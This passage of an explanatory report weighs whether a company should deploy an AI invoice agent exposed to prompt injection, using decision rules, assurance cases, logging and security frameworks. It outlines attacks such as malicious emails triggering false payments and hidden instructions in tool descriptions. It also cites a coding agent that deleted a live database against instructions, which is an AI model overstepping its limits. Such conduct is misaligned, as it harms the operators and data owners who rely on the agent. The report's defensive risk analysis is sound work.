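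Whether a probability can be defended can change with more testing. If the company sends several hundred malicious emails to a copy of its agent, it will learn more about how the agent handles known attacks, although the result will still depend on who wrote the emails. More testing will not settle how much the company should care about its suppliers' data.

### The decision table

The table shows illustrative net results for each option over six months, in thousands of euros. A contained flaw lets an attacker take as much as the limits allow, and an uncontained flaw lets an attacker get past them.

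| | No usable flaw | Contained flaw | Uncontained flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 200 | −100 | −800 |
| Restricted use | 120 | 90 | −180 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent saves work worth 200,000 euros in full use, with its present permissions, and 120,000 in restricted use, with tighter ones. In the table, a contained flaw reduces that value by the largest possible payment fraud, which is 300,000 euros in full use and 30,000 in restricted use. An uncontained flaw reduces it by an assumed 1 million euros in full use and 300,000 in restricted use. A flaw that nobody exploits during the six months counts as no usable flaw.

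### Two rules that need no probabilities

Under maximin, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, the company chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are −800 for full use, −180 for restricted use and 0 for waiting, so the company would wait.

The company would wait even if the chance of an uncontained flaw were one in a billion, because maximin doesn't take likelihood into account. Ellsberg objects that someone who uses maximin alone ignores even probability judgements that are supported by evidence. If doing nothing is free, the rule also forbids any project that could conceivably lose money.

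Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed, also counts missed gains. An option's regret in a given state is the difference between its result and the best result available in that state. The decision-maker chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret across states.

| | No usable flaw | Contained flaw | Uncontained flaw | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 0 | 190 | 800 | 800 |
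| Restricted use | 80 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Waiting | 200 | 90 | 0 | 200 |

Under this rule the company would choose restricted use over waiting, but by a margin of only 20,000 euros. If an uncontained flaw cost 330,000 euros in restricted use instead of 300,000, the company would wait.

The two rules disagree, so the company's choice between them expresses a preference. A manager who would be blamed for a loss but not for a missed saving will probably prefer maximin. Lempert and colleagues also report that Savage himself listed several faults of minimax regret, including that it can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters and that group members can manipulate the outcome by misstating how much weight they give to each possible future.

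### A range instead of a single figure

The company can also ask which probabilities would justify each option. If c is the probability of a contained flaw and u the probability of an uncontained one, the expected results in thousands of euros are

full use = 200 − 300c − 1,000u

restricted use = 120 − 30c − 300u

waiting = 0

If c is 20%, full use has the highest expected result when u is below about 3.7%, restricted use from there to 38%, and waiting above 38%. Changing c moves the lower threshold a good deal but hardly affects the upper one.

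| Probability of a contained flaw | Restricted use is best while the probability of an uncontained flaw is |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4% to 40% |
| 10% | 7.6% to 39% |
| 20% | 3.7% to 38% |
| 30% | 0% to 37% |

Such a range is much easier to defend than a point estimate. The company does not have the evidence against 5% and 20% that it would need to defend a figure of 10%, but to defend restricted use it needs only reasons to think that the probability is between about 4% and 38%. A security manager who believes the probability is 30% and a finance director who believes it is 5% can therefore both support restricted use.

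The company can argue that the probability is below the upper threshold by testing whether the limits hold. It is harder to argue that the probability is above the lower threshold, because it could well be 2%. But restricting use would cost little in that case, earning 108,000 euros instead of the 120,000 from full use. If the probability were 20%, full use would lose 60,000 euros, while restricted use would earn 54,000.

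For any analysis that uses probabilities, Lempert and colleagues recommend a similar check, asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. Ellsberg gives a psychological reason for working with ranges. A person's best guess "might vary almost hourly with his mood", but that person may be much surer of the worst expectation that is still reasonable.

He combined the two in a rule that gives each option a score. The score is w times the expected result under the best estimate, plus (1 − w) times the worst reasonable expected result, where w represents confidence in the best estimate. The decision-maker chooses the option with the highest score. Suppose the company's best estimate of u is 2%, but it considers anything from 1% to 30% reasonable, with c at 20%.

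| | Expected result at 2% | Worst expected result, at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 120 | −160 |
| Restricted use | 108 | 24 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |

The rule selects full use only if w is above about 94%. A company that trusted its estimate less would choose restricted use, even though full use would be better according to its best guess. Ellsberg noted that the rule is conservative and tends to favour familiar activities over innovations. He did not claim to have shown that people ought to follow it.

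### Robust decision making

Robust decision making extends this check to many uncertain quantities at once. Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND for problems where no forecast is reliable. Analysts look for an option that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in a wide range of plausible futures, rather than the best option under one forecast.

Analysts begin by listing four things: the actions available, the uncertainties outside their control, how actions and uncertainties lead to results, and the measures for judging those results. A computer then works out how each option would perform in hundreds to millions of scenarios. The analysts look for scenarios in which a promising option does badly, change the option to deal with them, and run the test again.

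The invoice decision is small enough for a spreadsheet. Suppose the company considers probabilities of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for a contained flaw, and 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% for an uncontained one. For each of the 25 combinations, it can use the formulas above to compare the expected results of the three options.

| | Scenarios in which it is best | Greatest shortfall from the best option, in euros |
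|---|---|---|
| Full use | 6 | 320,000 |
| Restricted use | 14 | 73,000 |
| Waiting | 4 | 190,000 |

In the remaining scenario, restricted use and waiting tie. The count of scenarios depends on which values the company included, so 14 out of 25 does not mean that restricted use has a 56% chance of being best. The shortfalls are more useful than the count. Restricted use is never far behind the best option, and its shortfall is largest when both kinds of flaw are rare, because the company then does work by hand that the agent could have done safely.

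The next step is to improve the option where it is weak. Lempert and colleagues found that no fixed strategy was robust in their worked example on global sustainable development, and they recommend strategies that adapt to new information. The company could start with restricted use and raise the daily cap when a better test gives a clean result. It could also shut the agent down as soon as any payment exceeds a limit. If c were 20% and a quick shutdown halved the loss from an uncontained flaw, from 300,000 to 150,000 euros, restricted use would be better than waiting whenever the probability of such a flaw was below 76%.

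The company then has to look for cases where the new plan fails. The shutdown would not help against theft of the supplier records, so the company should include scenarios with a much larger loss. At a 5% probability of an uncontained flaw, restricted use is still better than waiting unless the loss exceeds about 2.3 million euros. Someone who thinks the suppliers' claims could exceed that has a good reason to keep the agent away from the records altogether.

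The method is only as good as its set of scenarios. Lempert and colleagues say the greatest danger is too little variety in that set, and they advise analysts to include doubtful futures and remove them later if necessary. This helps with futures someone can imagine, but analysts can enter unnamed risks in the spreadsheet only as a loss with no specified cause.

### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong an estimate can be before a decision fails. For the invoice agent, with c fixed at 20%, it works as follows:

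1. Take a best estimate of the uncertain quantity, such as 10% for an uncontained flaw.
2. Set the lowest acceptable result, such as an expected gain of 30,000 euros.
3. Widen a band around the estimate, and find how wide it can become before some value inside it gives an unacceptable result.
4. Choose the option that tolerates the widest band.

In symbols, the robustness of an option d is

α(d) = max {α ≥ 0 : R(d, u) ≥ r for every u within α of û}

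where û is the best estimate, r is the lowest acceptable result and R(d, u) is the option's result when the true value is u.

Full use earns at least 30,000 euros if the probability is no higher than 11%, so the 10% estimate can be too low by one percentage point. Restricted use earns that much up to 28%, which allows an error of 18 points. Waiting never earns 30,000 euros. The company would therefore choose restricted use. But if it required only that it lose no money, waiting would meet that requirement at every probability and become the most robust option. The lowest acceptable result can therefore matter as much as the estimate, and the company should set that minimum before seeing which option it leads to.

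The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a longtime critic of info-gap theory, argues in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010) that its measure of robustness is a simple case of Wald's maximin, because it checks the worst value within each band. His more serious objection is that the analysis is local. It starts from one estimate and works outwards, although under severe uncertainty that estimate may be very poor. He concludes that this makes the theory thoroughly unsuitable for such problems.

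Defenders of info-gap theory reply that maximin requires a known worst case, which people facing severe uncertainty do not have, while info-gap theory requires only an acceptable result. On this view, a tolerance of 18 points means that the estimate could be wrong by up to 18 points and the result would still be acceptable. It does not mean that the truth lies within that range, so the people deciding have to judge whether the tolerance is enough.

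This reply works fairly well for the invoice agent. If the company's best estimate were 2% or 20% instead of 10%, restricted use would still tolerate more error than full use, because a higher probability of an uncontained flaw makes both options worse. Sniedovich's objection is much stronger when several uncertain quantities interact. A band around a poor estimate could then leave out the combinations in which an option fails, and searching the whole range of scenarios would be safer. The theory is still in use despite the dispute, and the 2019 handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* presents it as one of five approaches, alongside robust decision making.

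### When waiting for better tests pays

The decision table covers only six months, but the company can change its mind afterwards. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed such choices about developing natural land. An irreversible action has an extra disadvantage when the decision-maker may learn more later, because it removes the chance to act on what they learn. This holds even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk.

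The company can switch the agent off in a minute, but it may not be able to undo all the effects of using it. Switching off becomes expensive if the company has dismissed the staff who know how to process invoices or signed a three-year contract. If supplier records are stolen, the company cannot undo the theft. It can make stopping easier and limit the harm by retaining the staff, avoiding a long contract and cutting the agent's access to records it does not need. Restricted use then preserves most of the flexibility of waiting.

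If a good test is on its way, the company can run the agent in restricted form now and act on the test result when it arrives. Suppose that c is 20% and u is 10%, so restricted use is worth 84,000 euros over six months. A perfect test would let the company pick the best option in every state, raising the expected result to 158,000 euros. The test is therefore worth 74,000 euros for each six months of later use. The company gets this benefit whether or not it uses the agent in the meantime, so waiting would give up 84,000 euros and teach it nothing extra.

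Waiting makes sense if restricted use has a negative expected result, or if harm in the first six months would persist. Suppose u is 50% and c is still 20%. Restricted use would then lose 36,000 euros on average, so the company should wait. If a test became available that detected 80% of uncontained flaws and raised no false alarms, the company could start restricted use if the result was clean and keep waiting if the test flagged a flaw. That plan would be worth 36,000 euros over the following six months.

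With these figures, a clean result can change the decision only if the test detects more than 40% of uncontained flaws. If it detected only 20%, restricted use would still have a negative expected result after a clean test, so the company would wait whatever the result and the test would be worth nothing. A company that plans to wait should therefore ask which test result would lead it to start using the agent. If no likely test could produce that result, the company is rejecting the agent and may as well spend the money on something else.

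The length of the wait also matters. Padilla's tool for MCP servers appeared 20 months after the protocol. If restricted use were worth 84,000 euros every six months, a company that waited 20 months for the tool would have given up 280,000 euros.

### Whether a number is always possible

Some risk analysts would reject the idea that no probability can be defended. Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything* argues that people can learn to give calibrated estimates. Someone is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of their 90% ranges contain the true value. People train by answering many questions with known answers and checking how often their ranges were too narrow.

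Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) applies similar ideas to computer security. It divides a risk into how often losses occur and how large they are, then divides each of these further. Analysts give a range for each part, and a computer draws values from the ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of losses.

Advocates of quantification make a strong argument that the company's choice implies a probability even if the company refuses to state one. If it chooses restricted use over full use because of the expected result, and puts c at 20%, it is acting as if u were above 3.7%. Stating that figure lets other people challenge it, whereas the usual colour or word such as "moderate" hides the same judgement.

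Ellsberg's urns answer part of the argument for always assigning a probability. Many people kept their preferences after Ellsberg pointed out the conflict with the standard axioms, including Savage, who had formulated those axioms. Their choices did not reveal a single hidden probability. This shows that reasonable people can act on ambiguity, but it does not prove that they are right to do so, because they could all have been making the same mistake.

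Knight anticipated the idea behind calibration when he observed that people judge an estimate partly by the record of the person who made it. This is another way to put a unique case into a group, but he still thought it misleading to treat the result as an objective probability. A person's record on general questions may not carry over to attacks on AI agents, where the opponent adapts and the analyst may never learn the answer. If no one gets past the invoice agent's limits in six months, the analyst will not know whether 5% or 30% was the better estimate.

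In practice, the two sides may often reach the same decision. Suppose a calibrated analyst gives a range of 1% to 30% for an uncontained flaw, with every value equally likely and c at 20%. The average is 15.5%, at which restricted use earns about 68,000 euros and full use loses about 15,000. The range analysis also favours restricted use across most of that range. The dispute matters when the analyst's range extends well past 38%, because the average then depends on how the analyst distributes probability within the range, and there is little evidence to guide that choice.

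A company could reasonably use calibrated ranges as long as it keeps them as ranges. If a simulation then combines several guesses into a single figure, such as "an expected loss of 46,500 euros", a manager who was not at the meeting where the guesses were made may mistake it for a measurement.

### The case for a ban and the cost of delay

Some people would bar an agent from handling money or confidential data until adequate tests exist, and the government agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks comes close to such a ban. The best reason for a ban is the risk to people outside the company, which the decision table omits because it counts only the company's own gains and losses. If someone steals the 12,000 supplier records, the suppliers may suffer the resulting fraud, although they received none of the savings and never agreed to the risk. A ban would also give vendors a stronger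 reason to build the tests.

The first point justifies stricter limits on the records even where the company's own figures favour using the agent. It is less convincing as a reason to ban an agent that can read only one supplier's record at a time. A ban "until tests exist" also needs a definition of an adequate test. Without one, the ban could last indefinitely, because no test covers every attack.

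Others consider delay the greater danger. Mahmood (2026), in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, argues that security worries are keeping American companies and government agencies from the benefits of agents. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, published the brief, which openly favours rapid adoption. But Mahmood calls the worries legitimate and cites the coding agent that deleted a live database at the start-up Replit in July 2025, despite instructions not to. He proposes better security standards, guidance on deployment and research on reliability, much of which a supporter of a ban would also want.

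The decision table gives waiting a cost of zero. If waiting instead cost 30,000 euros, perhaps in overtime for finance staff, restricted use would have the better expected result whenever the probability of an uncontained flaw was below 48%, rather than below 38%. Under maximin, the company would still wait unless the delay cost more than 180,000 euros.

Unapproved use by staff could change the answer more sharply. If the company has no agent, some employees may paste supplier emails into their own AI tools, where the company's limits don't apply. Suppose the same kinds of attack work on those tools, so the results for waiting become −10, −40 and −250. Restricted use would then be better than waiting in every state, and neither maximin nor any estimate of the probabilities could justify waiting. These losses are invented, and the argument is convenient for anyone who wants to deploy an agent.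 The company should therefore check how much unapproved use there is, whether it could block the tools instead, and whether approving the invoice agent would reduce such use.

### Adding another state

Using the table also means assuming that its three states cover every possibility. Suppose a colleague proposes a fourth, in which an attacker uses the agent's skill to break into the company's other systems. The company would lose 2 million euros with full use, 700,000 with restricted use and nothing if it waited. The greatest regret for restricted use would rise from 180,000 to 700,000 euros, while for waiting it would stay at 200,000, so under minimax regret the company would now wait.

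Any state in which restricted use cost more than 200,000 euros and waiting cost nothing would have the same effect, however unlikely. Since there may always be unnamed risks, someone who opposes the agent can propose such a state. A supporter can likewise propose a state that favours using the agent, such as a staff shortage that makes waiting ruinous.

A choice based on expected results is harder to overturn. If c is 20% and u is 10%, giving the new state a 1% probability, taken from the state with no usable flaw, lowers the expected result of restricted use from 84,000 to about 76,000 euros. Waiting becomes the better choice only if the new state's probability reaches about 10%. The company therefore does not need a precise estimate. It can ask the colleague how an attacker would get from the skill to the other systems, and whether anything about the computer running the skill makes a probability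 as high as 10% believable.

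## Recording an assessment that states its own gaps

Suppose the company chooses restricted use for the invoice agent, with its tighter limits on payments and records. It bases that decision on tests of particular versions and some assumptions, knowing that some things could not be tested. If nobody records the versions, assumptions and gaps, a manager who finds "security assessment: passed" in a file six months later will probably think the assessment covered far more than it did.

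### The provisional assessment record

A provisional assessment holds only for a stated version and a limited time. For the invoice agent, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | False payments through the agent can cost at most 30,000 euros before staff stop it |
| Exact version | The model version, the standing instructions of 2 November, the agent's memory on that date, the payment limits, and fingerprints of the connector's and skill's code |
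| Evidence | Testers who used the agent's credentials could not pay 2,001 euros, exceed 10,000 euros in a day or pay an invoice that had no order |
| What the tools could not see | Attacks devised for this agent, backdoors in the model, and which files the skill's code can reach |
| Assumptions | Staff reconcile the accounts every third day and recognise false payments; an attacker who controls the agent gains no other credentials |
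| Greatest loss if the assumptions fail | 2.5 million euros a year if staff never recognise the payments; no known maximum if the attacker gains other credentials |
| Accepted by | The finance director, by name, on 9 November |
| Ends | On 9 February, or earlier if a listed event occurs |

The entry on what the tools could not detect should name the part of the system and the kind of attack involved in each gap, and mark the gap as untested or untestable. This entry is the easiest to fill with something useless, such as "all testing has limitations". For each untested risk, it should also list who will run the test and when.

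Someone with authority over the money, not the tester, should accept the record. Testers who have to approve the agent themselves have a reason to play down what they missed.

### Assurance cases and defeaters

A record like this lists the evidence but does not explain why it supports the claim. An assurance case sets out the claim, the evidence and the argument that connects them. According to *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, the nuclear industry began writing safety cases, the best-known type of assurance case, in the 1950s. Engineers later extended the idea to security.

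*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds side claims, which justify a step in the argument, and defeaters, which are doubts about any part of the case. A short case for the invoice agent has four parts:

1. Claim: false payments through the agent can cost at most 30,000 euros before staff stop it.
2. Argument: the payment system releases at most 10,000 euros a day, and staff reconcile the accounts every third day, so an attacker has three days.
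3. Evidence: the tests of the limits, and six months of reconciliation dates.
4. Side claim: the limits hold even if an attacker controls the agent, because a separate system enforces them.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a safety case that includes the claim that a drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is "unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it.

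The company's test with planted payments provides a rebutting defeater. Staff caught only 8 of the 20, so they may miss a real theft. If they missed payments at random at that rate, the chance of missing fifteen payments of 2,000 euros in a row, or 30,000 euros in total, would be about 1 in 2,000. But they might never recognise as fraudulent a payment to a genuine supplier, against a real order, for work that nobody did. A theft using such payments could continue well past 30,000 euros.

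The undercutting defeater concerns the skill. The testers tried to break the limits using the agent's own credentials, but nobody knows what else is on the computer where the skill runs. If a staff member has saved a password there that can approve larger payments, an attacker could bypass the cap. The tests therefore do not establish the claim, although it may still be true.

Under the procedure in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim becomes "unsupported" if investigation upholds a defeater of this exploratory kind. The company should therefore change the system or the claim, and here it does both. It switches the skill off until someone can run it on a computer with no other passwords. Once a week, it also asks the employees who placed the orders whether the goods or services arrived. A false payment can then go unnoticed for up to five working days, so the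 revised claim is:

If the skill is off and the listed versions are in use, false payments through the agent can cost at most 50,000 euros before staff stop it.

The new figure is higher, but the company has better reasons to believe it. The increase hardly affects the decision to use the agent. With a 20% chance of a contained flaw and a 10% chance of an uncontained one, the expected gain from restricted use over six months falls from 84,000 to 80,000 euros, before the cost of the extra checks. The revised claim also depends on a new assumption, that the employee who placed an order is not part of the fraud.

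Some defeaters remain open whatever the company does. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case in which one defeater is that continued use of AI agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. Its table of defeaters lists this as a problem that more evidence or better arguments cannot solve. The finance staff might check payments less carefully after a year in which the agent was nearly always right. The company cannot test next year's staff now, but it can plant another 20 payments every quarter and see whether the staff catch fewer.

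According to the same paper, many of its defeaters would be fatal to an argument that the AI is incapable of causing harm, but they matter less to the paper's own case, which relies heavily on controls. The claim about the invoice agent has the same advantage because it doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks.

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 things to document about defeaters. A small company could start by recording who raised the defeater, the version it applies to, its assumptions, the risk that remains after any remedy, and what would reopen it. It should also keep rejected defeaters and the reasons for rejecting them, so the next assessor doesn't have to repeat the argument. Gohar and colleagues have tried their format on two case studies but have not yet run user studies, so its benefits are unproven.

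### Events that reopen the assessment

The assessment needs an expiry date because some changes happen without notice, but three months is too long to wait after a change the company knows about. The record should also list the events that reopen the assessment and the work each one requires.

| Event | What to repeat | How the company finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Tests of how the agent responds to ordinary and malicious email | Notice from the vendor |
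| Connector change | The connector scan, and the same email tests | The fingerprint no longer matches |
| New permission | The reach analysis and the worst-loss calculation | Staff need the assessor's approval to change permissions |
| Newly published attack | That attack, on a copy of the agent, and a search of past activity | Monthly ATLAS updates and research papers |
| New assessment tool | Tests of the parts marked untestable | The same sources |
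| Near miss | Whatever supported the assumption that failed | Alerts and reports from staff |

A near miss is an event that could have caused a loss but did not. For example, the agent might try to pay an account that is not on file, and the payment system blocks the payment. The company should find out why the agent tried, even though it lost no money.

When relevant changes arrive weekly, a quarterly test is valid only about 8% of the time, but repeating every test after every change would be too expensive. The company can reduce the work by recording which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on. A model update, however small, affects every test of the agent's behaviour but not the test of the payment cap. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from NIST, warn that even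 small changes may bring risks that are "unknowable ahead of time", and that it can be impossible to predict the effect of changing a model without making the change and testing the result.

The record should also state what the agent may do in the meantime. The company could withhold a new permission until it has finished its analysis. After a model update, the payment system could lower the daily cap to 2,000 euros until the agent passes its tests again.

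### Logs that a later test can use

If researchers publish a new attack in March, the company will want to know whether anyone used it in January. It can find out only if it kept what the agent read as well as what it did. For each email, the log should contain:

- the complete text that the model received, including tool descriptions, the connector's replies and notes from memory;
- the versions of the model, standing instructions, connector and skill;
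- every tool call with its values, and what the receiving system did in response;
- the agent's reply, and a reference number that links the email to any payment.

With this log, the company can search old emails for the new attack or run them through a copy of the agent. A rerun needs the connector's original replies, because the supplier records may have changed since. If the copy calls a tool that the original did not, the log contains no reply for that call, and testers have to make one up. Reruns show how often an email would fool the agent, but only the original tool calls show whether it did in January.

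The Medicare breach went undiscovered for about three months, so logs that the company deletes after 30 days would often be useless. At 400 emails a day and, say, 200 kilobytes each, a working year takes up about 20 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Confidential supplier data gradually building up in the logs is a bigger problem than storage. The company should keep the logs where the agent can neither read nor change them.

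Megas and colleagues also recommend giving each AI system its own traceable identity and credentials. If the invoice agent used a clerk's login, the bank could not tell from its records whether the agent or the clerk had made a payment.

### Why CVE and CVSS suit AI flaws badly

A flaw found in ordinary software usually gets an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. A CVE identifier works best when the flaw affects a particular product, in a known set of versions, and the product's maker can repair it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) then rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

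| Flaw | Fit with CVE |
|---|---|
| The connector's code runs unchecked input as a command | Good, because the product, the versions and the repair are clear |
| A tool description on a hosted connector contains hidden instructions | Partial, because the maker can remove them but the service may have no version number |
| A malicious email sometimes causes a false payment | Poor, because the result depends on the model, instructions and tools together |
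| Two skills leak passwords only when used together | Poor, because each does what its maker intended |

A prompt injection flaw in a named product can still get an identifier if the maker releases a fix. But the fix may only make the attack succeed less often, and a deployer used to ordinary software could assume the flaw is gone.

A CVSS base score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access they need, and the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. It has no field for how often an attack succeeds, such as once in 200 attempts. The harm also depends on the agent's tools, since the same message might produce a silly reply from a chatbot and a 2,000-euro payment from the invoice agent. Deployers can adjust a CVSS score for their own systems, but they first have to work out what the agent can access and do.

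OWASP is developing an alternative, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Spektion, a security vendor, says it combines the CVSS base score of a published CVE with a score for agent-specific risk, a threat multiplier and a factor for safeguards. It therefore takes more account of what a particular agent can do. It is less helpful when a flaw has no CVE, because the assessor would have to work out a base score first. In mid-2026 AIVSS was still at version 0.8, the draft Huang (2026) announced in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP suggests using the scores to decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

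There is also no single place to report the flaws that don't fit. Megas and colleagues direct organisations to OWASP, ATLAS and the AI Incident Database for information, and note that new prompt injection techniques are more likely to appear in AI research than in the usual security sources. The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a centre for sharing information about AI threats. Until a standard channel exists, a deployer can report a flaw to the maker of each component involved. The report should give the component versions, the agent's tools, the number of attempts and successes, and the effect.

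### What official frameworks require

NIST is writing two sets of guidance on securing AI systems, but neither was final in late 2026. The first adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, through "overlays", each a fully specified set of controls for a particular kind of system. On 20 October, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order, so a deployer may have to search for both names. The second, the Cyber AI Profile drafted by Megas and colleagues, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

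| Guidance | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overlays for AI as a whole | Concept paper, August 2025 |
| Overlay for predictive AI | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| Overlays for single agents and for several agents working together | Proposed, with no published draft |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |

The invoice agent's company will therefore find no controls written for agents on NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST's Cyber SI Profile is further along. Comments closed in January, and NIST held working sessions in April and May. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in mid-November the *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

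Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities. This duty falls mainly on the system's provider, not its deployer. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that only pays supplier invoices is probably not high-risk, so the company may never have to comply with Article 15.

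None of these texts explicitly allows a company to document a gap instead of running a test. The closest is an outcome in the Profile under which organisations assess, record and track changes and exceptions. A company could record a missing test as an exception, but nothing in the draft establishes that this would be enough, and its comments on the same outcome stress the need to test changes. Article 15 calls for measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a company might argue that a documented gap is acceptable, but there is no exemption for cases where no adequate test exists. The provisional record is therefore useful mainly to the company itself, which should not present it to a regulator or customer as proof of compliance.

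### Whether such records become paperwork

Critics have long warned that safety cases turn into paperwork. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews their use in six British industries and reports criticism that poor safety cases had contributed to accidents by encouraging a "tick-box" approach. The best-known example is the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, has also warned of confirmation bias, because someone arguing that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

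Britain's offshore oil industry provides some of the best evidence on the other side. After 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, the government required a safety case for every installation. In *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, compared the risks at 13 installations before and after the planned improvements. Expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19.

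These were the operators' own predictions, not counts of accidents, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. Commercial modernisation and other changes after the disaster also contributed. Of 21 companies surveyed, 9 said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Managers generally supported the idea, but many found the process too bureaucratic, and one complained of having to write separate cases for identical installations. HSE estimated the industry's costs at 1.2 to 1.4 billion pounds by the end of 1995.

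A later HSE review found that people still generally considered safety cases the most effective way to regulate offshore installations, but it relied partly on surveys of the companies, safety representatives and regulators involved. Wilkinson, replying to Leveson, argues that published North Sea data do not support one of her criticisms. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, but note that this does not show they are ineffective. Few other safety methods have better evidence, because experiments on whole engineering projects are hard to run.

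The objection is a good reason to keep the record short and connect it to decisions. The public inquiry into Piper Alpha held that a safety case should primarily assure the operator that its own systems are safe, and only secondarily serve compliance. The company can apply this by having someone who did not write the case look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt its claims, and by counting how often the record leads to a lower limit, a delayed update or a new test. If it has led to none of these after a year of weekly connector updates, it is probably being kept only for compliance.

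The company can also enforce the expiry date automatically. The payment system could set the agent's daily cap to zero on 9 February unless the finance director renews the record. The renewal form could require the result of the latest planted-payment test, to discourage the director from renewing the record without reading it. If everyone forgot about the record, the agent would stop paying invoices, and someone would have to open the record to restart payments.
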